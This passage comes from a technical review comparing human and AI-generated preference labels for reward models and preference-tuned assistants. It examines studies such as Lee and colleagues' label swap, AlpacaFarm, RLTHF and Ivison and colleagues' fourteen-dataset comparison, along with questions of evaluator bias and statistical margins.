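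They then used their reward models to pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers written by an assistant. Across 113 reward models, the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. They also used reward models to train assistants with PPO. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced assistants of about the same quality, as long as they suited the assistant. The results were much worse when a reward model came from a different starting model than the assistant, or when it had trained only on Skywork's pairs and then scored answers to Tulu's prompts. The second failure is a transfer problem that can't be predicted from a single benchmark score.

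More recent work uses the same methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes its prompts mainly from UltraFeedback, collects new preference pairs for them and tests the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2. A good result would show that training on the pairs helps reward models recognise correct answers, but not that people would agree with the choices.

Two other studies from 2026 are better suited to testing whether reward models learn something general. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains a reward model on human or other trusted labels from one kind of preference data and uses it to label more pairs of that kind. The study then trains a stronger reward model on these machine-made labels and tests it both on held-back pairs of the same kind and on other kinds that neither model has trained on. If the stronger model improves only on the first test, it has learned patterns specific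 to its source data.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), from October, uses 155,577 pairs judged by Arena users and a copy of the same pairs labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Reward models trained on either version, or on mixtures of the two, are then tested on science, mathematics and coding questions labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. Because the prompts and answers are identical in both versions, any consistent difference in accuracy between models trained on one and models trained on the other must come from the labels.

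## Experiments that change only the labels

In a label swap, researchers train otherwise identical models on two sets of labels for the same pairs, so any consistent difference between the models must come from the labels.

If the labellers agree on 70% of pairs, the two training sets differ in only 30% of their labels, and the experiment tests only the effect of that 30%. In many of those pairs, the two answers will be nearly equal, so either label does little harm. Training on labels from labellers with somewhat different tastes can therefore produce very similar assistants.

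A swap also can't show how the labellers would compare on other material. For example, many pairs in HH contain similar answers, which are hard for anyone to rank, so the result of a swap on HH may not hold for the more varied pairs that GPT-4 labelled in UltraFeedback.

### Three tasks rated by people

Lee and colleagues, at Google, ran their label swap on three tasks. For summarisation, they used 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from OpenAI. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they used the earliest part of HH, which has over 40,000 training pairs for each. PaLM 2 L, the large version of a Google language model from 2023, produced the machine labels. The assistants and reward models were all versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

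PaLM 2 L labelled each pair by choosing the better of two answers. For summaries and helpfulness, it wrote out its reasoning first. For harmlessness, the prompt included two worked examples instead. The team had tried up to eleven prompts per task and kept the one whose labels best matched human labels on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so the machine labels were not wholly independent of human ones. They also ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. On summaries, the model picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first.

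The labels recorded the probability that PaLM 2 L gave to each option, such as 0.6 and 0.4. If $p$ is the probability for one answer and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for that answer minus its score for the other, the loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

When $p=0.6$, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(\Delta)=0.6$, a score difference of about 0.41, and rises if the scores move further apart. A human label has $p=1$, so its loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The machine labels therefore contained information about which pairs were close that the human labels lacked. Because the swap changed the form of the label as well as the labeller, it does not quite isolate the effect of the labeller.

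The team then trained the assistants with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Three people ranked the assistants' answers to each held-out prompt. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful.

| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels that match human ones | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Reward model accuracy, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
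| Reward model accuracy, machine labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Assistant trained with human labels | Beat SFT 73% of the time | Beat SFT 64% of the time | 76% of replies harmless |
| Assistant trained with machine labels | Beat SFT 71% of the time | Beat SFT 63% of the time | 88% of replies harmless |

When raters compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained on machine labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Neither figure differs significantly from a tie. Both assistants wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, so the team also estimated win rates at equal length. Their summary win rates against the SFT model fell to about 60%, but the two assistants remained close.

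A tie in this experiment doesn't rule out a small difference. The team collected ratings on about 2,000 prompts, spread over many comparisons. A comparison with 500 prompts, for example, would have a margin of error of around four percentage points. The ties also come only from datasets where preference training worked. The team also tried the Stanford Human Preferences data, but neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement over SFT there after the correction for length.

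Machine labels did better than human labels by 12 points on harmlessness, but raters judged only whether a reply was harmless, so an assistant that refused every request would score 100%. The way HH was collected may also have contributed to the gap, because Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful reply, while PaLM 2 L was presumably asked a question much closer to the one the raters answered.

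### Why less accurate reward models did just as well

On helpfulness, the reward model trained on machine labels was 8 points less accurate than the one trained on human labels, yet raters liked the resulting assistants equally. This is likely because the accuracy test used held-out choices by the same crowdworkers who had labelled the human training set, so the reward model trained on human labels could gain accuracy by learning their habits. A different group rated the finished assistants, and they had no particular reason to share those habits.

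The same mismatch appeared between two sets of machine labels. Labels from a detailed prompt with written reasoning matched human labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for labels from a bare prompt. The reward model trained on the detailed-prompt labels was less accurate on held-out human choices (74.2% versus 77.9%), but raters preferred its assistant in 59% of comparisons.

Lee and colleagues suggest that labels that agree better with people's lead to better assistants, but their results are mixed. When PaLM 2 XS did the labelling, agreement on summaries fell to 62.7%, yet the assistant trained on its labels still beat SFT 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for PaLM 2 L's labels. The 15-point drop in agreement apparently made little difference, while a gain of under two points was enough for a clear win in the prompt experiment. Each result comes from only one pair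 of assistants, so chance could explain some of this.

The 78% agreement on summaries slightly exceeds the 73 to 77% at which OpenAI's human labellers agreed with one another, but the team calculated it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. The figure would probably be lower across all pairs.

Training the reward model on both human and AI labels for summaries did not help. The resulting assistant beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, and the difference was not significant. A second label on a pair adds little information when the two labels mostly agree.

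The team also trained an assistant without preference pairs. PaLM 2 XS scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and raters preferred this assistant's summaries to those of the assistant trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels 60% of the time. A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, so it becomes less reliable as the assistant changes. Scoring answers directly with a language model avoids this problem. Part of any weakness of machine labels may therefore come from the reward model trained on them.

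### GPT-4 against screened crowdworkers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, got a less favourable result for machine labels. They started from LLaMA 7B, tuned it on example answers to 10,000 instructions, and had it write two answers to each of another 10,000. Both sets of instructions came from Alpaca, a collection that an OpenAI model wrote.

Sixteen crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk labelled the pairs. The researchers had tested 34 applicants and kept those who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. One set of machine labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt. Another came from 13 simulated annotators, which the researchers created by varying the language model and the prompt. They then flipped 25% of the simulated annotators' choices at random.

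The team added the noise because they were building a simulator that would let other researchers develop training methods cheaply and run only the final version on human labels. The simulated labels therefore had to cause the same problems as human ones, including over-optimisation. As PPO pushes the reward higher, people at first like the assistant more, but later they like it less because it has begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This happened with the human labels and the noisy simulated labels, but not with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 labels alone would have concluded that it was safe to train for much longer.

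GPT-4's consistency explains at least part of this. The team measured how often one label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same kind of annotator. The rate was 35% for human labels, 43% for the noisy simulated labels and 10% for GPT-4's labels.

The 805 test instructions came from five other datasets, including the helpful part of HH, so this swap did test the models on somewhat different prompts. People compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

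| Training | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| SFT only | 44% |
| PPO with noisy simulated labels | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the five-point gap between them is probably real.

The noisy labels produced no improvement. The annotator pool matched the human majority 65% of the time before 25% of the labels were flipped, and about 57.5% afterwards ($0.65\times0.75+0.35\times0.25$). Reward models usually still rank responses correctly despite random label errors, but 10,000 pairs give them little chance to average out this much noise, and PPO then amplifies the mistakes that remain.

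Human labels won here but only tied in the Google experiment. One possible reason is that the 16 workers who labelled AlpacaFarm's training pairs apparently also judged the finished models, which would favour a model trained on their own preferences. Google's raters had not labelled the training data. The screening may also have made the AlpacaFarm workers' labels more consistent than HH's, since Anthropic did not filter its workers by label quality.

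### Whether method rankings carry over

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether the simulator ranks training methods correctly. They trained and judged models with simulated labels, did the same with human labels, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings.

That comparison included existing systems such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, which almost any judge could rank correctly. Without them, the correlation is 0.94, based on six models. Two of the six had only gone through SFT, and those were the two that swapped places. The evidence that rankings of preference methods carry over comes from only four methods: PPO, picking the best of many answers, tuning on those best answers, and further SFT on the chosen answers. All four ranked in the same order with both kinds of label.

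AI labels can also reproduce a ranking of methods more easily than they can replace human labels. PPO was the best method in the simulator, but the PPO model trained there did no better than SFT when people judged it. The researchers could use the simulator to choose the method, but they still needed human labels to get the benefit.

### Small labellers that learn from people first

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 L labelled pairs from instructions, with at most a few examples. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) instead trained a very small model, OPT-125M, on part of the human labels in HH and had it label the remaining pairs. Its labels extend the crowdworkers' judgements to new pairs, so their success is weak evidence on whether GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback can replace human labels.

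The small model, OPT-125M, was first trained with SFT and DPO on the human-labelled part. It then labelled the remaining pairs, marking the answer with the higher implicit reward as preferred. A larger model was trained with SFT on those preferred answers and DPO on the new labels. For comparison, another copy of the larger model was trained on the same pairs with the original human labels.

A reward model built on Mistral-7B scored the trained assistants' answers. It was trained on both human and GPT-4 labels, because its dataset, Unified-Feedback, includes HH and UltraFeedback. With OPT-1.3B as the assistant, the average score was 4.84 for OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 for human labels. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the difference may be due to chance. The gap was larger with Mistral-7B as the assistant,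 where the average was 7.90 for OPT-125M's labels and 7.19 for human labels.

GPT-4 also compared the assistants on 100 prompts, and the win rates were all close to 50%. With so few prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about ten points. No people rated the answers.

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out why they still worked so well, Tao and Li compared them with human labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same level of agreement.

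| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Match with human labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels with 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the pairs on which OPT-125M disagreed with people, with its labels | 0% | 4.01 |
| Only the randomly flipped pairs | 0% | 1.53 |
| No tuning | – | About 2.2 |

Labels with the same share of "errors" had very different effects. Random flips reverse obvious choices as often as difficult ones, and training only on the flipped pairs left the model worse than no tuning. When OPT-125M and people chose different replies, the Mistral reward model scored the choices similarly on average, with 5.17 for OPT-125M's and 5.53 for people's. In one such pair, a user asks how a pacemaker helps the heart. Both replies explain how the device regulates the heartbeat, and the reward model scored them 11.99 and 11.76.

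The reward model agreed with the human label in most of these disputes and with OPT-125M's in 44.3%. Tao and Li stress the 44.3% and take it as a sign that human labels are unreliable. A fairer reading is that many of the disputed pairs have no clearly better answer, which would explain why it matters so little who labels them. GPT-4's lower consistency on disputed pairs supports this. When asked ten times about the same pair, it gave its more common answer 66% of the time if the pair was disputed and 84% if it was not.

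In the same set-up, OPT-125M's labels gave better results than labels from GPT-4 with a prompt based on Google's. Tao and Li conclude that a small model trained for the task can label better than a large one given only instructions. However, the reward model used to score the outcome was trained on HH, so it may have favoured labels that followed HH's conventions.

Perhaps the more useful finding is that this takes few human labels. The results stayed close to those for human labels even when OPT-125M had learned from a sixteenth of the data, roughly 6,000 pairs.

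### Weighting labels by confidence

If the small model's mistakes are mostly on close pairs, an obvious improvement is to rely less on those. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, did this by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(\Delta)-0.5\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the small model's scores for the answers it chose and rejected. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a difference of 0.8 gives 0.38, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. Close pairs therefore hardly affect training.

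They also replaced the small model's implicit reward with the score from an ordinary reward model, which learned from 30% of the human-labelled data and labelled the other 70%. They used DPO and two variants of it to train assistants with 13 and 14 billion parameters, then measured how often a reward model scored the tuned assistant's answer above the SFT model's. On HH and the Reddit summaries, the average win rate across all these tests was 64.3% for human labels, 63.9% for labels made by Tao and Li's method, and 67.8% for the weighted labels. The study also includes UltraFeedback, but the labels it lists there as human came from GPT-4.

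The gain of 3.5 points doesn't show that the small model labels better than people, because the weighted method reduces the influence of close pairs while the human-labelled version counts every pair equally. Selecting clear pairs might have helped the human labels too. Each result also comes from a single training run. The SFT stage used the answers each labeller had chosen, so if each assistant was compared with its own SFT model, a poor starting point would make the later improvement look larger.

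The unweighted labels gave a more puzzling result. When Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M by the earlier method, its labels matched human labels on only 52.1% of HH pairs, barely better than guessing and far below the 60.6% that Tao and Li had reported. Yet assistants trained on such labels scored about as well on HH as those trained on human labels. Perhaps the small model's labels favoured some feature of answers that the judging reward model also scores highly, even though the crowdworkers did not favour it. If so, the reward model's scores are a poor measure of what people want.

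The earlier method did less well on summaries. Across four sizes of OPT assistant trained with DPO, its labels averaged 50.0% and human labels averaged 55.2%. Tao and Li had found that the small model's labels did better than human labels on the same dataset, with the same OpenAssistant reward model as the judge. So the finding that a tiny labeller can match people on summaries has not held up consistently.

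The judge for HH was Skywork-Reward-V2, whose training data combines human and machine labels. According to the 2025 paper *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people supply verified labels, and language models, guided by these, label and filter far more pairs than people could. The developers collected 40 million pairs this way and trained on 26 million. The model's high scores on reward-model benchmarks show that a mostly machine-labelled dataset can work very well when people steer the labelling. But the model learned from both kinds of label, so those scores don't make it a neutral judge between them.

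### Using human labels to correct the machine

Human labels are most useful on pairs that the machine mislabels, but finding those pairs normally requires human labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way around this requirement.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The team then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Suppose GPT-4o nearly always prefers replies that answer the question, but in one pair picks an evasive one. The reward model will probably still score the evasive reply lower, because it has learned the general pattern. When the reward model disagrees with a label it was trained on, that label is therefore likely to be wrong.

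The method automatically reverses the labels where the reward model and GPT-4o disagree most strongly, and sends the pairs with the next strongest disagreement to people. The team then trains a new reward model on the human-labelled pairs and the pairs on which the previous reward model and GPT-4o clearly agreed, duplicating the human-labelled pairs several times to give them more influence. After several rounds on a quarter of the dataset, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

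With human labels for 6% of HH, accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on HH only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Sorting can show where GPT-4o's labels are inconsistent, but not where they consistently differ from people's preferences.

These accuracies are surprisingly high. After the final relabelling, a reward model reached 91.8% on HH, whereas Google's reward models trained on human labels reached 72 to 76%. People disagree often enough that the limit for ordinary HH labels is probably well below 90%. The "human" labels in this experiment must have been much more predictable than those in the original dataset, perhaps because the team had filtered out difficult pairs. Correcting 6% of the labels might help far less on the original data.

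The team then trained assistants with DPO and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the assistants' answers with those of an SFT model.

| Training labels | HH: win rate against SFT | Reddit summaries: win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
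| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

It is unclear whether human judges would also prefer the 6–7% version to full human labelling. On HH, the assistant trained only on GPT-4o's labels did worst, so Claude does not seem to favour machine labels as such. The larger differences, such as the nine points between GPT-4o's labels alone and the corrected labels, would therefore probably also appear with human judges.

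The lead over full human labelling is only 2.4 points on HH and 2.1 on summaries. Even with 1,000 test prompts, each win rate would have a margin of error of about three points. One reward model also decided the label for every pair, which makes the relabelled data unusually consistent and may suit a single judge with stable preferences better than a group of people who disagree. Xu and colleagues credit the lead to cleaner data, which is plausible, but only human ratings could show whether the cleaning also removed things that some people like.

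### Results by task and evaluator

The table compares full label swaps only. It leaves out mixtures and weighted labels, because these change more than the labeller.

| Task and study | Machine labeller | Evaluator | Human labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 L | People | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.2% | 59.2% |
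| Helpfulness, Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 L | People | 64% | 63% |
| General instructions, Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 55% | 50% |
| HH, Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.7% | 49.2% |
| HH, Tao and Li | OPT-125M, trained on human labels | Reward model | 4.63 | 4.84 |
| Harmlessness, Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 L | People | 76% | 88% |

Labels from large general-purpose models match human labels most reliably on summaries, where human and model evaluators both found a difference of two points or less. A good summary has fairly clear requirements, such as covering the main ideas and adding nothing false. Helpfulness depends more on what a particular user wanted, and there the machine labels either tie with human labels or fall short by up to several points. Machine labels clearly beat human labels only on harmlessness, in one study that did not count how useful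 the replies were.

The choice of evaluator doesn't explain the pattern. Human evaluation produced both the tie on helpfulness and the five-point deficit for GPT-4's labels on general instructions. On HH, machine labels had a larger deficit when Claude was the evaluator than in any human evaluation, so model evaluators don't always favour machine labels.

The labeller's prompt may matter more than how new the model is. Google's team chose its prompts by how well the resulting labels matched human labels, and PaLM 2 L's labels clearly improved helpfulness. Xu and colleagues deliberately did not tune their prompt, and labels from GPT-4o, a newer model, gave no improvement over SFT on HH. The two teams also used different training methods and different parts of HH, so the prompt is only one possible cause of the difference.

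None of these experiments had people relabel UltraFeedback's pairs, which would be the most direct test of its GPT-4 labels. Relabelling the whole dataset would be expensive, but a much smaller test could still be useful. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human labels and $242 for each human evaluation of a finished model, and that was enough to detect a probable difference of five points.

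## Comparisons of models tuned on different datasets

A developer tuning an assistant usually takes an existing dataset whole, with its prompts, answers and labels. Comparisons of whole datasets match that choice and cover more kinds of request than comparisons that change only the labels. But the prompts and answers can also differ between datasets, so a better result may not come from better labels.

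### One starting model and fourteen datasets

Ivison and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2, and used DPO to tune a separate copy on each of 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. They evaluated every copy on 11 benchmarks in six categories, without human raters, then averaged the scores within each category and averaged the categories.

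| Training data | Labels from | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| HH | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Site users | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
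| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Site users | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Crowdworkers | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, single overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of four scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

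Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic datasets generally beat human-labelled ones. The six human-labelled sets in their study average 55.9 and the six synthetic ones 58.6. But most of that difference comes from Chatbot Arena's low scores and UltraFeedback's high ones. Without the two Arena sets and the two versions of UltraFeedback, the averages are 57.3 and 57.6. The study is therefore good evidence for using UltraFeedback, but only weak evidence that machine labels are better in general.

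Chatbot Arena's average is low mainly because training on its 2024 votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The safety benchmarks test whether a model produces hateful text when provoked, and whether it refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. Ivison and colleagues infer that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. HH also has human labels, but training on it raised the safety score slightly, to 93.1. Lin and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between reward models trained on these two sources, so the effect carries over from reward models to finished assistants.

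The two AlpacaFarm rows differ in dataset size as well as labels, since the GPT-4 set has twice as many pairs as the human one. The model tuned on human labels scored 0.6 points below the SFT model, and the one tuned on GPT-4 labels scored 0.1 above it. A difference that small could easily come from chance in training. When Dubois and colleagues compared equal numbers of these labels, human judges preferred the results from the human labels. The benchmark averages don't show this advantage, perhaps because most of the benchmarks don't measure what people prefer.

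Tuning on HelpSteer matched the average score from tuning on HH, with about a seventeenth as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues think this is because HelpSteer's annotators scored several qualities separately, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. The two versions of UltraFeedback test this explanation more directly because they share prompts and a labeller. Using the separate scores there added 0.7 points.

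### Where UltraFeedback's lead comes from

Ivison and colleagues also trained with DPO on a version of HH cut to 60,908 pairs, the size of their copy of UltraFeedback. They did this to save computing power and compare DPO with PPO on equal amounts of data, but the results also help show whether size explains UltraFeedback's lead.

| Category | SFT only | HH | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback's lead over HH |
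|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.2 | 55.3 | 0.1 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 3.3 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 1.7 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 9.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 93.4 | 91.9 | −1.5 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 6.2 |
| Average | 56.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 3.2 |

The model trained on the smaller HH set scored nearly as well as the one trained on the full set (57.8 against 58.1), so UltraFeedback's lead has little to do with the number of pairs. The lead doesn't depend on DPO either, since with PPO the UltraFeedback model averaged 62.2 and the HH model 57.9. In the PPO runs, each assistant was trained on prompts from its own dataset, so UltraFeedback's wider range of prompts may have helped in training both the reward model and the assistant.

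Truthfulness and instruction following account for about four-fifths of UltraFeedback's lead in the table. In the other four categories, UltraFeedback leads by 0.9 points on average, mostly because of reasoning. Both large gains come from benchmarks that may be connected to UltraFeedback. TruthfulQA, the truthfulness benchmark, supplied some of UltraFeedback's prompts, and two of the three instruction-following benchmarks use GPT-4 as the judge.

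### The truthfulness gain

Ivison and colleagues trained their main UltraFeedback models on Argilla's cleaned version of the dataset, which leaves out the TruthfulQA questions used in their evaluation.

They also trained models on the prompts from each of UltraFeedback's six sources separately, presumably taking the TruthfulQA prompts from another edition of the dataset. Training on the TruthfulQA prompts alone gave a truthfulness score of 55.7, slightly below the SFT model's 56.6. Training on the academic tasks from FLAN gave 62.4, and each of the other sources gave at least 58.4. TruthfulQA has fewer than a thousand prompts, which may be too few to change a model much. Still, one would expect some improvement if seeing the questions in training helped a lot.

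A higher score doesn't require GPT-4's labels. Training on the full HH set, whose prompts crowdworkers wrote for the project, raised the score by 9.0 points, to 65.6. With 60,908 pairs, the gain was only 3.4 points, which could be chance, since a score based on 817 questions has a margin of error of about that size. Ivison and colleagues found that dataset size had an even stronger effect with answers ranked by votes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The model scored 67.4 after training on 500,000 of those pairs, but 56.2 after training on 60,908. UltraFeedback's advantage is that relatively few pairs produce a large gain.

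It is less clear what the gain means for users. The score is the share of answers that two trained classifiers rate as both truthful and informative. Meta's own Llama 2 Chat 13B scored 88.0, far above every Tülu model, although its factuality score was two points lower than the Tülu SFT model's. Training on each of the 14 datasets also left factuality within a point of the SFT model's score. So preference training probably changed how the models answer misleading questions, for instance by making their answers more careful, and added little factual knowledge.

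Djuhera and colleagues tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model on a dataset of only coding tasks, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 to 56.2. Tuning the same model on UltraFeedback raised the score only to 50.3. The coding data added just half a point to a Qwen model's score, so the effect is not consistent across models. Still, TruthfulQA is a doubtful measure of truthfulness if training on coding tasks can raise scores this much.

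If one ignores TruthfulQA completely, UltraFeedback's lead over the equal-sized HH set falls from 3.2 points to 2.0.

### GPT-4 labels and a GPT-4 judge

Most of those remaining two points come from instruction following. One of its three benchmarks, IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, such as to write more than 400 words. The other two, AlpacaEval 1 and 2, use GPT-4 to choose between the assistant's answer and another model's. A model trained on GPT-4's labels may score well on these two by matching GPT-4's preferences.

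A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows how this inflates a score. Suppose people choose between answers by their quality, while GPT-4 responds to quality plus some taste of its own, such as a liking for bold text. Compared with a rival's answers, the tuned assistant's answers are better by $a$ in quality and by $b$ in GPT-4's taste. Then

$$P(\text{people prefer it})=\sigma(a),\qquad P(\text{GPT-4 prefers it})=\sigma(a+b).$$

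If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.4, people prefer the assistant to the rival 60% of the time and GPT-4 prefers it 69%. If a second assistant, tuned on human labels, had the same $a$ but no gain in GPT-4's taste, GPT-4 would prefer it to the rival only 60% of the time. The two assistants would then score nine points apart on a GPT-4-judged benchmark, although people would like them equally. Human evaluations can produce the same kind of gap if the workers who labelled the training data also judge the finished models, as AlpacaFarm's workers apparently did.

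*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that this kind of bias is widespread. In its experiments, the judge was related to the model that generated the training data: they were the same model, they belonged to the same family, or one was derived from the other. In each case, the judge favoured the student trained on that model's data. The generating model also wrote the answers, so the bias could be weaker when a model supplies only the labels. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the labels and also wrote roughly one in 17 of the answers.

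When Ivison and colleagues weakened the PPO penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising while its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell. They suggest this happened because the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder for its reward also raised the scores given by AlpacaEval 2's GPT-4 judge. Longer training had a similar effect. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving over three passes through the prompts, but IFEval peaked about halfway through the first pass and mathematics peaked at the end of it. They advise against relying on model-judged benchmarks alone.

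These trends suggest, but don't show, that the AlpacaEval gains didn't reflect real improvement. An assistant could become better at conversation, even as judged by people, while getting worse at arithmetic.

The Chatbot Arena results also suggest that circularity is not the whole explanation. The assistants tuned on Arena votes scored 50.8 and 50.7 on instruction following, close to the 51.1 from tuning on UltraFeedback's overall scores and well above the 45.4 from tuning on HH. Arena's labels come from people, so its models had no GPT-4 labels to imitate. Some human-labelled data can therefore supply what HH lacks in this category, even with only 20,000 pairs. Arena and UltraFeedback both contain answers from many models and include real user requests to chatbots, which may matter more here than whether a person or an AI labelled the data.

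### How people judged an assistant tuned with UltraFeedback

The direct way to test for circularity is to have people judge the same answers that GPT-4 judged. Cui and colleagues did this on a small scale. They used PPO to train the chat model UltraLM-13B on UltraFeedback's prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's average win rate on three sets of prompts rose from 52.9% to 69.7% after training.

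The reward model in this experiment was UltraRM, which had been trained on human-labelled pairs as well as on UltraFeedback, so the assistant did not learn from GPT-4's labels alone. The test prompts were also somewhat familiar, since two of the three test sets, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, share their sources with UltraFeedback.

The three students who took part in the agreement study then compared some of the tuned assistant's answers with those of a rival model. Cui and colleagues used the majority verdict and dropped pairs on which all three students gave different verdicts, which left 266 pairs. They don't say how many came from each test set, but the reported percentages are consistent with 91 from Evol-Instruct and 82 from UltraChat, which leaves 93 from AlpacaEval.

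| Prompts | Rival | Pairs | GPT-4: win / tie / lose | Students: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Davinci003 | 93 | 83.9% wins | 78.5% wins |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | 57.1 / 8.8 / 34.1% | 68.1 / 17.6 / 14.3% |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 61.0 / 17.1 / 21.9% | 46.3 / 19.5 / 34.1% |

Averaged over the three sets, the assistant won 67.3% of the time when GPT-4 judged and 64.3% when the students did. Cui and colleagues describe the judgments as mostly consistent, but the averages agree largely because two disagreements cancel out. The assistant had 12 more wins with GPT-4 as judge than with the students on UltraChat prompts, and 10 fewer on Evol-Instruct prompts.

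Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 12-pair difference in wins between GPT-4 and the students on UltraChat. In the agreement study, GPT-4 differed from the students' majority on 31% of pairs, which would be about 26 of the 82 UltraChat pairs. If each of those disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the net difference in wins would typically be about five pairs ($\sqrt{26}\approx5.1$), and the observed difference is 2.4 times that. The same calculation for Evol-Instruct gives 1.9 times the typical difference, which is borderline. The contrast between the two test sets is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 was 15 points more favourable than the students on UltraChat and 11 points less favourable on Evol-Instruct, and a gap of 26 points is about three standard errors. These calculations account only for chance in the choice of pairs, and three other students might have judged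 the same pairs differently.

GPT-4 was a more generous judge than the students on two of the three sets, but on Evol-Instruct it recorded 31 losses where the students recorded 13. This suggests that it didn't simply give extra credit to any assistant trained on its labels. GPT-4's apparent mistakes on reasoning problems can't easily explain the 18 extra losses, because there may have been as few as 19 such problems, in which case the judges would have had to disagree on nearly all of them.

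The rival, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is also an OpenAI model, and GPT-4 may favour answers that resemble its own, which would work against the tuned assistant. A cleaner test would have both GPT-4 and people judge two assistants, one tuned on GPT-4's labels and one on human labels, against the same rival. This would show whether GPT-4 rates only the first assistant more favourably than people do.

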